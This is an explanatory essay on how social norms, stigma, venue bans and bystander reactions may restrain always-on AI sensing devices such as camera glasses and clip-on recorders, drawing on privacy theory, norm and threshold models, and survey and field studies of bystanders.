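# Social norms and public backlash as limits on always-on AI sensing

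## What is ambient AI sensing, and what would it mean for norms to limit it?

Ambient AI sensing is the use of devices that continuously or almost continuously capture people and places, and whose output AI interprets, stores or searches. The devices include camera glasses, pendants that record conversation, doorbell cameras, and roadside cameras that log license plates. Some laws restrict them, but much of the resistance has been informal. People object, pubs and courts make house rules, and towns cancel contracts with camera suppliers. *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg in September 2026, describes privacy fears that could slow the adoption of AI wearables. It reports the strongest reaction against the Ray-Ban glasses that Meta makes with the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica.

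A wearer is someone who uses a body-worn device, and a bystander is anyone captured by another person's device, knowingly or not.

### The sensing chain

Ambient AI sensing turns a moment in one person's day into an answer on another person's phone in six steps: capture, transmission, inference, storage, search and sharing. The Looki L1, a 32-gram clip-on camera with three microphones that went on sale in August 2025, goes through all six.

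*Black Mirror?* (Ma, Govers and colleagues, 2026) describes Looki's wearable as event-driven, meaning it records a short clip when it detects a meaningful change in the wearer's surroundings or activity. The company's own description, in *What is Auto Mode?*, differs a little. The wearer picks an interval, and software then records more often when more is happening. One setting Looki lists records five seconds of every minute, for about nine hours on a charge. That comes to about 540 clips and 45 minutes of video a day, and a colleague who sits across the table for an hour could appear in 60 clips.

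*Transmission.* The device first stores clips locally. The wearer can upload them manually or turn on a feature that uploads whatever it needs. According to Looki's *AI wearable privacy and data security*, the device deletes its own copy 12 hours after an upload.

*Inference.* Software works out from the clips where the wearer was and what was happening, and writes a daily summary. Looki runs no models of its own for this and instead sends material to outside providers, listed on its product page as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. On the same page, Looki claims that the device "processes everything locally", which is hard to reconcile with using outside providers. It also promises end-to-end encryption, which ordinarily means that nobody in between can read the content, but acknowledges elsewhere that it and its AI providers may temporarily decrypt what a feature needs. A bystander would therefore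 have trouble finding out who could see a clip.

Looki says in its *Privacy policy* (2026) that its main servers are in Oregon, but says on a help page that they are in the user's own country or region. Saved clips, summaries and journal entries can stay in the account until the wearer deletes them or closes the account.

The wearer searches the archive by asking questions in ordinary language. Ma and colleagues identify the method as retrieval-augmented generation, in which software retrieves the stored fragments that best match the question and a language model writes an answer from them. One of Looki's sample questions is "Who did I spend the most time with this week?" To answer it, the software needs some way to tell the people in the archive apart.

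Looki says the wearer can ask for a video diary about a particular person, place or period. The wearer can then share it with anyone. The company may also share data with service providers, a buyer of the business, or the police and other authorities.

Looki relies largely on the wearer to protect bystanders' interests. Its policy requires wearers to get explicit consent for what they capture and forbids use in places such as dressing rooms, restrooms, medical facilities and government agencies. A reviewer for TechSpective (2026) wore the camera at a comics convention, the CES electronics fair and business conferences, and found it useful, even fun, as a memory device. It is hard to imagine a wearer getting explicit consent from everyone in view at a trade fair.

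### Who controls the devices

The Looki L1 belongs to one of several families of device, and they differ in whom a bystander could even complain to.

| Device | Who controls it | Whom it captures | Who can receive an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera glasses | The wearer | Anyone the wearer faces | The wearer, on the spot |
| Pendants, pins and clip-on cameras | The wearer | Anyone within sight or earshot | The wearer, if the bystander spots the device |
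| Doorbell cameras and smart speakers | The household | Visitors, couriers and neighbours outside; family and guests indoors | The household |
| Street cameras, including license plate readers | Police, a council, a business or a residents' association | Every driver or pedestrian who passes | Whoever pays for the cameras |

Control is looser than the table suggests, because the companies that make the devices often process or hold the data, and wearers increasingly let the device choose when to record. Camera glasses have a built-in camera and microphone and usually connect to an AI assistant. Normally the wearer starts each photo or video with a button or a spoken command. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* describes a feature, open to early-access users in the United States and Canada, that chooses what to film. Once the wearer starts a session, the glasses take a continuous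 series of low-resolution images. Meta's AI examines these for something worth keeping, such as a birthday cake or a soccer goal, and the glasses then film a clip. The recording light, a small LED meant to tell bystanders that the device is capturing images, comes on for the clip, but Meta doesn't mention a light for the low-resolution images.

Pendants and similar wearables may have no camera. Amazon offers one called Bee, which captures the wearer's conversations through the day and builds a profile of the wearer's commitments and relationships. A button starts and stops it, and a green LED shows when it is recording.

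### What inference adds to the worry about being photographed

People used to worry that somebody might take their picture without asking and that somebody else might see it. Taking a picture also used to involve a visible gesture. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out that a person who saw a phone go up could object or step aside, whereas someone wearing a camera can start recording with a murmur or a touch. Drawing on earlier research, they compare phones, headsets and camera glasses on how easily others can detect an intent to record, how clear the shared expectations are, and how much automated recognition happens at the moment of capture. Phones do best on the first two and camera glasses do worst, and camera glasses also do the most automated recognition. In their account, the risk therefore shifts from somebody reviewing footage later to software inferring a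 person's health or affiliations on the spot.

Ma and colleagues also argue that AI turns a captured moment into a record that the wearer can search, interpret and possibly use as evidence. People who appear in an hour of video are fairly well protected because nobody has the patience to watch it all, but a written summary removes that protection.

AI can also draw inferences about people without storing pictures of them. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses that would collect audio continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so that the wearer could later ask an AI what they had seen or heard. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the report in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses* (2026), Meta would not store the raw footage, the wearer could not retrieve it, and executives had discussed leaving the recording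 light off. Meta replied that it does not comment on internal prototypes. MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) says that one proposed version would rely on metadata drawn from the sound and images. That design should reassure bystanders who worry only about embarrassing photographs, but it does very little for those who mind a stranger's AI assistant having a record of where they were and what they talked about.

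Errors also matter more once a system keeps what it infers. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, rank smart-glasses systems on six levels that run from plain capture to persistent memory, action on the wearer's behalf and links to robots. They argue that persistent memory changes who has to answer for mistakes, because a false memory can affect other people long afterwards, while a user can retry a question that got a wrong answer.

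### Contextual integrity

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, rejects the common argument that people in public have already given up their privacy. It says that being visible to others in a public space does not make it acceptable to "catalog and identify everyone". The most influential theory behind that position is contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argued that people judge the gathering and spread of information by the norms of the setting it comes from, and that surveillance in public places can violate those norms.

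The theory describes any flow of information with five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information is shared, such as confidentiality, consent or compulsion. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A friend who confides in the wearer over dinner expects confidentiality and probably a confidence in return. If the wearer has a Looki L1 running with cloud features on, the friend is still the subject, but the recipients now include a company's servers and an AI provider, the information is a recording instead of a memory, and a privacy policy the friend has never read sets the conditions.

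Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, compares electronic toll tags with cash tolls, an example close to license plate readers. A toll collector who took cash did not know who the drivers were and kept at most a passing memory of a car's colour and the time of day. A tag sends an identity number to a database that holds past transactions and card details, and that record is complete, permanent, central and open to many people besides the collector. The comparison counters the view that tags pose no new threat because drivers are out in public anyway. A plate reader does much the same as a tag on an ordinary street, to drivers who never signed up for one.

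*Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, a later guide by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, allows three outcomes when an analyst compares an information flow with the norms: it conforms, it breaches one, or no norm covers it, which they call a lacuna. Wang and colleagues think ubiquitous capture by camera glasses is roughly a lacuna, since nobody has settled the transmission principles for it. Much of the disagreement over the backlash is about whether such sensing breaches a norm or falls into a lacuna. People who think the backlash protects them see a breach of rules that everyone already knew, such as not secretly recording a private conversation, while those who think it is a passing panic see a lacuna that will fill in as people get used to the devices.

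Nissenbaum concedes that the theory favors established practices. She therefore treats a breach of norms as a reason to examine a new practice, not as proof that it is wrong. The next step is to ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting and wider values such as freedom and fairness. A wearable that helps someone with dementia get through the day, a use some online commenters proposed for the Looki L1, might pass this test, while the same device worn by a manager in a staff meeting would fail.

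The law professor Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, thinks this flexibility is the problem. To judge a novel device, someone has to choose an older setting to compare it with and then weigh competing values. Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted the theory, well-funded companies that litigate often would get more of these choices decided in their favour over time, reducing the privacy that the law protects. This is a prediction about judges, and Diamantis does not claim that rival theories would do better. But people outside court can also choose different comparisons. Looki presents its camera as a keeper of memories, which suggests a diary, while a dinner guest might compare it to a hidden microphone.

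Contextual integrity helps explain why people get angry. Whether the anger restrains anything is a separate, factual question.

### Five kinds of restraint

A man who walks into a pub wearing camera glasses is following a *social norm* if he takes them off because he believes that people in pubs generally do and that the other drinkers expect him to. Both beliefs matter, so a rule that everybody privately favours is not yet a norm if nobody thinks others follow it.

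*Stigma* is the loss of standing he suffers for owning the glasses, whatever he does with them. The drinkers may think less of him even when the glasses are folded on the table. A *venue ban* is the landlord's refusal to allow the glasses inside, and it applies only on the premises. BNN Bloomberg notes that the pub chain Wetherspoon is among several British venues that have restricted camera glasses.

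A *local ban* is a city or county rule that forbids or restricts a sensing technology. Many local bans bind only city departments, so a ban on police use of facial recognition (software that matches a face in an image to a named person or a stored face) would not apply to the man in the pub. A *statute* is a law passed by a state or national legislature. It can apply to the wearer, the landlord and the manufacturer, and is backed by penalties.

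Looki's list of forbidden places is a contract term rather than any of these. It is based on the norm against filming in changing rooms, and Looki mostly relies on the wearer to follow it.

Norms and stigma push manufacturers in different directions. A wearer can satisfy a norm by switching the camera off, but can escape stigma only by giving up the device or disguising it. Zhang and colleagues write the designer's task as a constrained optimisation: make the system as useful as possible while keeping delay, energy use, heat, privacy risk and social disruption each below a ceiling. The last two constraints are

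$$r_t^{priv} \leq r_{max}, \qquad c_t^{soc} \leq c_{max}$$

where $r_t^{priv}$ is the privacy risk at time $t$ and $c_t^{soc}$ the social cost. Disapproval raises the social cost. A designer can bring it down again by building glasses that intrude less, or by building glasses that fewer people notice, and the second remedy does nothing for the privacy risk.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

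Pressure can reduce the number of devices in use, change their design, keep them out of certain places, or restrict what anyone does with the data. It can have one of these effects without the others. In July 2026, the same week the super-sensing report appeared, Meta announced that its second-generation glasses would shut off the camera if they detected that someone had tampered with the recording light. This design change followed public pressure, but it would do little for bystanders if a later model were designed to sense continuously with the light off. Google's planned glasses raise a similar doubt. According to eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain*, the protected light signals that someone can review the captured content later, and Google has not explained which camera uses the light covers.

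A drop in a device's use is weak evidence that norms limited it, because a device can also fail for being expensive or dull. Showing that disapproval was the cause takes further evidence, such as buyers who cite it, a company that changes course after complaints, or different levels of use in two similar places where only one has a ban. Such evidence doesn't settle whether the limit was good, since a rule that keeps a voyeur's camera out of a gym may also keep out a blind member's visual aid.

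Another test is how long the limit lasts. If a venue stops enforcing a ban after a few months, or a company drops a design promise with its next model, the ban or promise limited the technology only briefly.

Social pressure can also lead to substitution, where people or companies replace a rejected device or supplier with another that senses much the same things. Meta was reportedly preparing camera-free glasses in September 2026, which would remove the lens but not necessarily the microphones. Looki already sells its clip-on camera partly as an answer to the discomfort that camera glasses cause. The company argues that glasses on the face are "socially ambiguous", while a wearer can turn a clip-on camera inward or put it down. If people buy clip-on cameras instead of camera glasses, counting only glasses would make social pressure look successful, even though the people around the wearer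 would still be recorded.

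## How can disapproval restrain a device that no law forbids?

The drinkers in a pub can't fine a man for wearing camera glasses, but they can stare at him, change tables, ask him to take the glasses off or talk about him afterwards. If he expects enough of this, he may leave the glasses at home. Whether he does depends largely on what he believes about the other drinkers, and on whether they can tell that he has a camera.

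### Norms rest on expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society*, builds a theory of social norms on such beliefs about other people. The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives a formal definition. Take a rule $R$, a type of situation $S$ and a population $P$. The situation has to be one in which people's interests conflict but everybody could gain from restraint. $R$ is a social norm in $P$ if a large enough part of $P$ knows that the rule applies in $S$ and prefers to follow it on two conditions:

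- Each of these people believes that enough of $P$ follows $R$ (an empirical expectation).
- Each also believes that enough of $P$ expects them to follow $R$ (a normative expectation). Some people need nothing more. Others comply only if they also think that those people might punish or reward them.

The people Bicchieri calls conditional followers stop following a rule if they come to believe that nobody else follows it, even though their preferences haven't changed. An advertising campaign that showed everyone in a restaurant wearing camera glasses could therefore weaken a norm against wearing them without persuading anyone that filming strangers at dinner is fine.

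The definition also helps explain what happens when people can break a rule unseen. Bicchieri's example is a norm against premarital sex. Neighbours can see pregnancies but not behaviour, so couples who avoid pregnancy go undetected. People who complied only for fear of punishment then ignore the norm in private while still endorsing it in public. Bicchieri suspects that such norms last longer than others because nobody can see how few people comply, and that they may collapse quickly once people find out. A norm against secretly recording dinner companions could likewise appear widely followed for years even if few people complied.

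People often follow norms without thinking. According to Bicchieri, they match a new situation to ones they remember, and the match brings a rule to mind. A raised phone looks like photography and reminds people of the rules about it, but glasses with a camera may not, because they look like ordinary glasses.

### Neighbours who enforce rules without courts

In *Of Coase and Cattle*, the law professor Robert Ellickson (1986) studied how people in rural Shasta County, California, dealt with stray livestock. In parts of the county the law called closed range, a cattle owner had to pay for any damage the animals did while trespassing. In open range, the owner generally owed nothing for accidental trespass on unfenced land. Ellickson found that neighbours settled their disputes the same way in both. They thought owners should control their animals whatever the law said, and that a victim should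 put up with minor damage, phone the owner and help fetch the animal. In most years, nobody sued over trespassing livestock in the county's courts.

Residents first punished a bad neighbour with gossip. If that failed, they threatened the neighbour's animals and sometimes hurt them. Next they complained to county officials, then informally demanded money, and turned to lawyers last. Gossip usually worked because residents shared water supplies, fences and a volunteer fire department, and expected to go on doing so for years. One man who had lost six or seven tons of hay to a rancher's cattle turned down the rancher's offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred having the rancher in his debt.

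That rancher, whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis, is also an example of gossip failing, because he didn't care what the small landowners around him thought. They guessed that he would at least want the respect of other big cattle operators and reported him to the county cattlemen's association, but he didn't care about that either. One neighbour eventually took him to court and led a failed campaign to have the county close the range.

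An office worker who wears a recording pendant is in roughly the same position as a Shasta County rancher, since colleagues can make work unpleasant for years. A stranger wearing camera glasses on a train is more like Frank Ellis, because the other passengers don't expect to see him again. If he is travelling with friends, he falls somewhere in between, because the strangers have no lasting influence over him but his friends can tease him about the glasses for weeks.

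Two other features of ranching make the comparison less encouraging for bystanders. A stray cow carries a brand and leaves a half-eaten field, so the victim knows what happened and often whose fault it was, whereas a recording leaves no trace for the bystander to find. Ranchers also forgave each other's strays because they expected their own animals to stray eventually. People who own no camera have no such reason to be lenient, but more people will have one as camera ownership spreads.

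Informal enforcement can be rough, too. Six landowners told Ellickson that they had threatened to kill trespassing animals, which is a crime in California. Informal enforcement may also be less separate from law than the 1986 article suggests. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's later book based on the study, notes that in places he seems to accept that law affects informal order.

### Norms beside law, price and design

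Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, treats norms as one of four constraints that act on a person at the same time. The others are law, markets and "architecture", by which he means the physical world as people find or build it and, online, the software. Norms, like law, threaten punishment after the act, but the community imposes it rather than the government. Markets constrain through price. Architecture works without a threat, since a wall stops a snoop whether or not anybody disapproves of snooping. Lessig introduced the approach in *The New Chicago School* (1998) to combine economic and norm-based accounts of regulation.

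The constraints can support or undermine each other, as Lessig's example of a shop shows. Suppose a guard wrote down each customer's name and an employee followed them around, timing how long they looked at each shelf. Customers would notice and could shop elsewhere. A website can do the same thing without their noticing, because online surveillance is "not self-authenticating", meaning that nothing about it reveals that it is happening. Camera glasses can make recording in a pub just as hard to notice. The recording light is a piece of architecture meant to reveal the recording, and the drinkers' norm depends on that light. If a manufacturer makes the light dimmer, the norm gets weaker even though no drinker has changed their mind. A law could instead require a bright light and leave the drinkers to enforce their norm.

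In *Demystifying Lessig*, Mayer-Schonberger (2008) argues that Lessig relies too heavily on market choices, and so treats social problems as a series of isolated individual decisions and pays too little attention to process. This criticism also applies to the next example, in which each wearer weighs the pros and cons alone.

### A worked example of notice and objection

All the numbers in this example are invented. A wearer gets 3 units of benefit a day from a pair of camera glasses and meets $n = 40$ people. A share $p$ of them notice the camera, a share $q$ of those who notice object, and each objection costs the wearer $k = 5$ units of embarrassment or inconvenience. The expected daily cost is

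$$C = n \times p \times q \times k$$

Suppose a wearer encounters 40 people a day, gains a daily benefit of 3 from the glasses, and loses 5 with each objection. If half of those people notice the glasses and 5% of those who notice object, the wearer can expect one objection a day. The expected loss is $40 \times 0.5 \times 0.05 \times 5 = 5$, which is more than the benefit, so the wearer leaves the glasses at home. If only 5% notice, the wearer can expect one objection every ten days. The expected loss falls to 0.5 a day and the wearer takes the glasses out, even though people dislike cameras just as much as before. With these numbers, the wearer breaks even when 30% notice. Predicting whether people will wear a real device requires measured rates of notice and objection.

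So far the example treats the objection rate as fixed, but it may well fall as camera glasses spread. People who wear them have less reason to object to somebody else's, and others get used to them. Let $x$ be the share of people who wear the visible version, and let the objection rate fall in proportion, so that the cost becomes

$$C(x) = 5(1-x)$$

Wearing the glasses is worthwhile when the burden of disapproval, $5(1-x)$, is less than the benefit of 3, so the tipping point is $x = 0.4$. If 35% of people wear them, the burden is 3.25 and some wearers stop. Disapproval then grows, and more stop until nobody wears them. If 45% wear them, the burden is 2.75. Others start wearing them, which lowers the burden further, and eventually everybody does. The same people with the same tastes could end up in either state and stay there. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*,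 the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling's early work on such models was that they may have more than one equilibrium.

Changing how many people notice moves the tipping point:

| Share who notice | Cost per day to the first wearer | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 40% |
| 40% | 4 | 25% |
| 30% | 3 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.5 | None: wearing pays from the start |

Disguising the camera a little therefore makes it easier for a device to come into common use, and a manufacturer that disguises it well doesn't have to persuade anyone to accept it. Google Glass, with its hardware in plain view beside one eye, was near the top of this table, while cameras inside ordinary-looking frames are further down.

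Early stigma has the opposite effect, and that effect can last after the stigma fades. Suppose half the people in a town wear the visible glasses, which is above the 40% needed for use to keep growing. A wave of ridicule then doubles the penalty a wearer suffers from each objection, from 5 units to 10. This raises the tipping point to 70%, and because the town is now below it, people stop wearing the glasses. A year later the ridicule has died down and the penalty is back to 5 units, but so few people wear the glasses that the town is still far below 40%, and use doesn't recover. People who think the glasses are useful would call this a waste, while people who think they are dangerous would say the first year is the time to object, because objections have the most effect then.

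By the same arithmetic, a company could get people to start wearing the visible glasses with a discount, a free subscription or some prestige worth more than the 2 units a day that the first wearer loses. It could withdraw the incentive once more than 40% were wearing them. A better AI assistant would also help, because raising the benefit from 3 to 4 lowers the tipping point to 20%. The tipping point applies to the share of wearers among the people a wearer meets, so an office or a university campus could pass it while the rest of the country was still far below it.

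All of this depends on objection falling as use grows, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does. Those who call the backlash a passing panic expect it to fall. Those who think it protects people may expect it to rise, because ten cameras in a room are worse than one and more incidents make more opponents. Suppose the cost starts at 2 and rises with use, so that $C(x) = 2 + 5x$. Use then grows until 20% of people wear the glasses, where the cost reaches 3. Above that level some wearers give up the glasses, and below it new ones join. Norms would then keep use at this modest level indefinitely, with no tipping point.

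### When people have different thresholds

The people in the example are identical, which real people are not. The sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, built a theory on the differences. A person's threshold is the share of others who must do something before that person will do it too. If $F(x)$ is the share of people with thresholds no higher than $x$, and $r(t)$ is the share who have joined in by time $t$, then

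$$r(t+1) = F[r(t)]$$

The process stops when $F(r) = r$.

Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, the two of them bring in the third, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with somebody whose threshold is 2, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would report a mob in one case and a lone troublemaker in the other, even though the two crowds are almost identical.

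A person's threshold for wearing camera glasses depends partly on how much they benefit from them. With the invented costs above, someone who gains $g$ units a day has a threshold of $1 - g/5$, so a gain of 4.5 units gives a threshold of 10%. A blind person whose glasses read out signs and menus might gain 6 units, and would wear them even if nobody else did. Others will follow only if the next few people have thresholds low enough to continue the chain.

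Small differences can matter just as much in less contrived crowds. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. If the standard deviation is below about 12.2, no more than about six people join in, but just above that figure almost everybody does. He finds no obvious sociological explanation for this jump, which follows from the mathematics. Chance can also prevent a riot. If crowds of 100 form at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, more than half of them will have one rioter or none, even though the city as a whole has the thresholds for a full riot.

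A friend's choice can also influence people more than a stranger's. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people out of 100 have joined in, and a man with a threshold of 50% is holding back. If he counts each friend twice, and 15 of his 20 friends have joined, he sees the share as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and he joins too.

Granovetter concludes that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". If camera glasses catch on in one city and flop in another, people in the second city don't necessarily care more about privacy. Joining in doesn't necessarily show approval either. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think stealing was right or especially want to do it, but went along because they would have lost status by refusing. Likewise, if everyone in a room wears camera glasses, many of them might still prefer that nobody did.

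Granovetter's evidence for the theory was modest and came from a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated women's thresholds from 18 villages and used them to predict what happened in the other five. The threshold model did worse than standard methods when the estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more than half. Granovetter advised caution even about the good results, because Dozier could not have measured some of the explanatory variables before the women made their decisions.

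### What the arithmetic leaves out

The invented example counts only the wearer's gains and losses. It leaves out the harm to a bystander who doesn't object but talks less freely, so it can't show whether people would be better off if everybody wore camera glasses or if nobody did. It also assumes that every wearer minds an objection equally, though an objection wouldn't bother someone like Frank Ellis. Finally, it gives the wearer only two choices and omits the option of buying a device that fewer people notice.

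The example doesn't fit every kind of ambient AI sensing either. A license plate reader has no wearer for people to disapprove of, and whoever pays for it may never meet the drivers it records.

### Can a committed minority overturn a convention?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a small group that refuses to change its behavior can change everyone else's. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members worked in random pairs. Both partners saw a picture of the same face and typed a name for it. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, according to the *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't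 know how big the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

The confederates whom the researchers had placed in each group now began typing a different name and kept using it. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and by the end an average of only 6% of the other players were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and a majority of the other players adopted the new name in every group. Two matched groups differed by just one confederate, and the new name won a majority only in the group with the extra one.

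Earlier estimates of the share needed ranged from 10% to 40%, so the experiment narrowed the range for this task. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be universal. In their simulations, the tipping point is about 24% if people remember their last 12 rounds, which is roughly how the players behaved. It rises to 40% if people remember 100 rounds. Centola and colleagues put it below 10% if people like the new option twice as much as the old one.

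Another reason not to apply the figure to camera glasses is that the experiment involved no conflict of interest. The players had no stake in either name and lost money only when they failed to match, so in Bicchieri's terms they had a convention, not a social norm. With camera glasses, the wearer gains something that the bystander may lose. A bystander can also look away, while the players had to answer and paid for every mismatch.

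The finding that still applies despite these differences is that a slightly larger committed group can get a completely different result. That group could be wearers who keep their glasses on whatever anybody says, or bystanders who object every time. Buyers who leave their glasses in a drawer most days wouldn't count.

### When silence looks like approval

Twelve people in a railway carriage notice a passenger's camera glasses, and all twelve dislike them. Each sees the other eleven looking calmly at their phones and decides that nobody else minds. So nobody speaks, and the wearer also concludes that nobody minds. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which people in a group privately feel the same way but each believes that the others feel differently, because everybody behaves alike in public. The term applies when most of the group make this mistake, not just one person.

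Bicchieri reports a case of people misjudging their peers. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent a flat to an unmarried couple. All said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing pluralistic ignorance*, apply the idea to drinking among students, whose habits grow more alike over time under social pressure.

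In the worked example, the 5% who object are the people who speak up, and many more could mind. Suppose 20 people notice the camera in a day, ten of them mind, and one says so. If one more of the ten spoke up, the first wearer's daily penalty would double to 10 and the tipping point would rise from 40% to 70%, without anybody's opinion changing. Granovetter describes the same obstacle in terms of thresholds: enough people may already be willing to act, but they don't because they don't know about each other. A sign on a pub door or one loud complaint could be enough to show them that others mind too.

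The mistake can also work in the opposite direction and preserve an unpopular restriction. Bicchieri describes a community where most women privately dislike wearing a veil. Each sees the others wearing one, takes this as a sign of religious conviction, and assumes that they expect the same of her. A norm against camera glasses could persist in the same way after most people had stopped caring. People who wanted to wear the glasses would leave them at home to avoid offending others, who were leaving theirs at home for the same reason. From outside, a pub with such a norm would look just like one where the regulars really did object, and the only way to tell them apart would be to ask people in private.

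## Do bystanders notice recording, and do they object?

When researchers ask people in private, most say they would mind a stranger recording them with camera glasses and would do something about it. Studies in cafés and outside a stadium suggest that far fewer act. Many people don't notice a camera near them, and those who do notice often say nothing.

### What people say they would do

Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of phones and camera glasses came up earlier, also surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 wearers in mainland China. Everyone first saw pictures of camera glasses and an explanation of the recording light, then read six scenes in which someone records with the glasses: sightseeing with travel companions, shopping in a crowded mall, taking notes at a meeting, finding the way around a hospital, attending a party at a friend's home, and working out in a gym. Bystanders imagined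 encountering the person recording, and wearers imagined being that person.

On a scale from 1 to 7, bystanders rated their concern about their own privacy at 5.07 on average, while wearers rated their concern for the people around them at 4.59. Bystanders worried most in the gym (5.46) and the hospital (5.26). Wearers thought recording was more reasonable than unreasonable in every scene, but only slightly so in the gym (4.17, with 4 as the midpoint). The gap in concern between the two groups was widest at the party (0.79 points), so wearers may misjudge the concern of friends as well as strangers.

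Bystanders also said what they would do if they discovered that someone was recording them. They could choose several answers.

| Response | Share of bystanders, lowest to highest scene |
|---|---|
| Try to avoid the camera | 52–80% |
| Show discomfort with a gesture | 31–51% |
| Ask the wearer to stop | 26–51% |
| Ask the wearer to delete the recording | 31–39% |
| Complain to the authorities | 0–13% |
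| Do nothing | 10–15%, but 35% in the meeting |

Avoiding the camera was the most popular response. It protects the bystander but puts the least pressure on the wearer of the glasses, who may never notice it. But the wearer has to deal with a gesture or a request. Formal complaints were most popular in the gym and the hospital, which have staff to complain to.

The meeting result is some evidence against the idea that norms work best among people who know each other. Long relationships can also make people reluctant to start a quarrel, and Wang and colleagues suggest that workplace dynamics discourage resistance.

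Bystanders and wearers disagreed most about control. Bystanders wanted a say in whether the wearer shared the recording, and they wanted the wearer to ask for consent first. Wearers were significantly less willing to offer either. In the gym scene, the gap was about one point for sharing and 0.8 points for consent. Across all six scenes, the groups did not differ significantly over whether wearers should disclose that AI would analyse the recording.

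Wearers did say that disapproval matters to them. When asked what would lead people to protect bystanders' privacy, 57% picked social pressure and the wish to avoid conflict, while 39% picked legal requirements. Moral responsibility got 62%, but that figure may be inflated because it is the most flattering answer.

### Does concern fade as people get used to the glasses?

In Wang and colleagues' statistical results, concern fell with experience among wearers but stayed high among bystanders at every level of familiarity. If the backlash were a passing panic, we would expect bystanders to worry less too once they knew the technology. The paper's discussion section describes bystanders' concern as declining gradually, which doesn't quite match the statistical results.

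The survey compared different people at one point in time, so the difference may arise because people who already worried less are more likely to buy camera glasses. If experience with the glasses does cause the difference, rising sales would weaken objections mainly by turning bystanders into wearers, and people who never bought a pair would still object.

The study has other limitations. Only 23% of the "wearers" had ever used camera glasses, so most were potential wearers. They came from enthusiast groups, brand communities and forums, while the bystanders came from university mailing lists. More than 80% of the respondents had a degree, and about 93% of the bystanders were 35 or younger. Wang and colleagues warn that results from China may not carry over to Western countries. Most importantly, they measured intentions, and it is much easier to tick "ask the person to stop" on a form than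 to say it to a stranger in a gym.

### What people do near a real camera

For *In Situ with Bystanders of Augmented Reality Glasses* (2014), Denning, Dehlawi and Kohno took a mock-up into eight Seattle cafés in spring and summer 2013, when Google Glass was new. One researcher bought a drink and sat down to work wearing video glasses with a dummy camera attached. Another sat nearby, watched the customers and later interviewed 31 of them.

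Eleven of the 31 bystanders had not noticed the glasses, which is a high number given that the researchers favoured people who had visibly reacted or were likely to have seen them, and that the mock-up was much more conspicuous than today's camera glasses. Sixteen people were indifferent to being near such a device, twelve were negative and one was positive. Seventeen wanted the wearer to ask permission before recording, though some thought that was impractical or felt helpless to insist on it. A dance student said she would approach a wearer who bothered her, but Denning and colleagues don't describe anyone doing so.

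Half the customers said that recording with glasses could be subtle. Eight also said that people wouldn't expect it because such glasses were rare, and one man thought people would become aware of it if the glasses became popular. If he was right, wider use would lead more bystanders to recognise the glasses, though fewer of those who did might still care.

*An Exploration of User and Bystander Attitudes About Mobile Live-Streaming Video* (Faklaris, Blevins and colleagues, 2019) describes two tests of whether bystanders notice a raised phone, run in August 2016 in a city in the American Midwest. In the first, a member of the team walked among soccer fans socialising outside a stadium before a match, holding up her phone and describing the scene aloud as if broadcasting it live. A colleague filmed the crowd from a distance. Of roughly 90 people near her, 15 visibly reacted. When another performer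 did the same at a rooftop gathering of ten volunteers, all ten looked.

Most of the people Faklaris and colleagues interviewed did not realize that the woman they saw was supposedly broadcasting. They thought she was recording a video for later, making a call or playing Pokémon Go, which had just come out. Most were comfortable when they learned of the broadcast. Eight of the 20 disliked something obtrusive about it, such as the narration or how close she stood, and only five said they would make an effort to block such a broadcast. The researchers report no confrontations.

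Probably more than the 15 people counted noticed the phone, because people can see one without turning their heads. The team had also put up signs around the area about the video recording, so people who minded could go elsewhere. Even so, most of the crowd carried on around a woman who was holding up a phone and talking to it, and someone wearing camera glasses wouldn't have to do either.

*You are Being Watched* (Singhal, Neustaedter and colleagues, 2016) compared reactions to phones and wearable glasses. According to Faklaris and colleagues' summary, all nine students interviewed in a university building wanted people to ask before recording them. They accepted a phone in a public place more readily, and a camera that kept moving more readily than one that stayed on them. Three of the four women said they would feel more uneasy if a man was using the camera.

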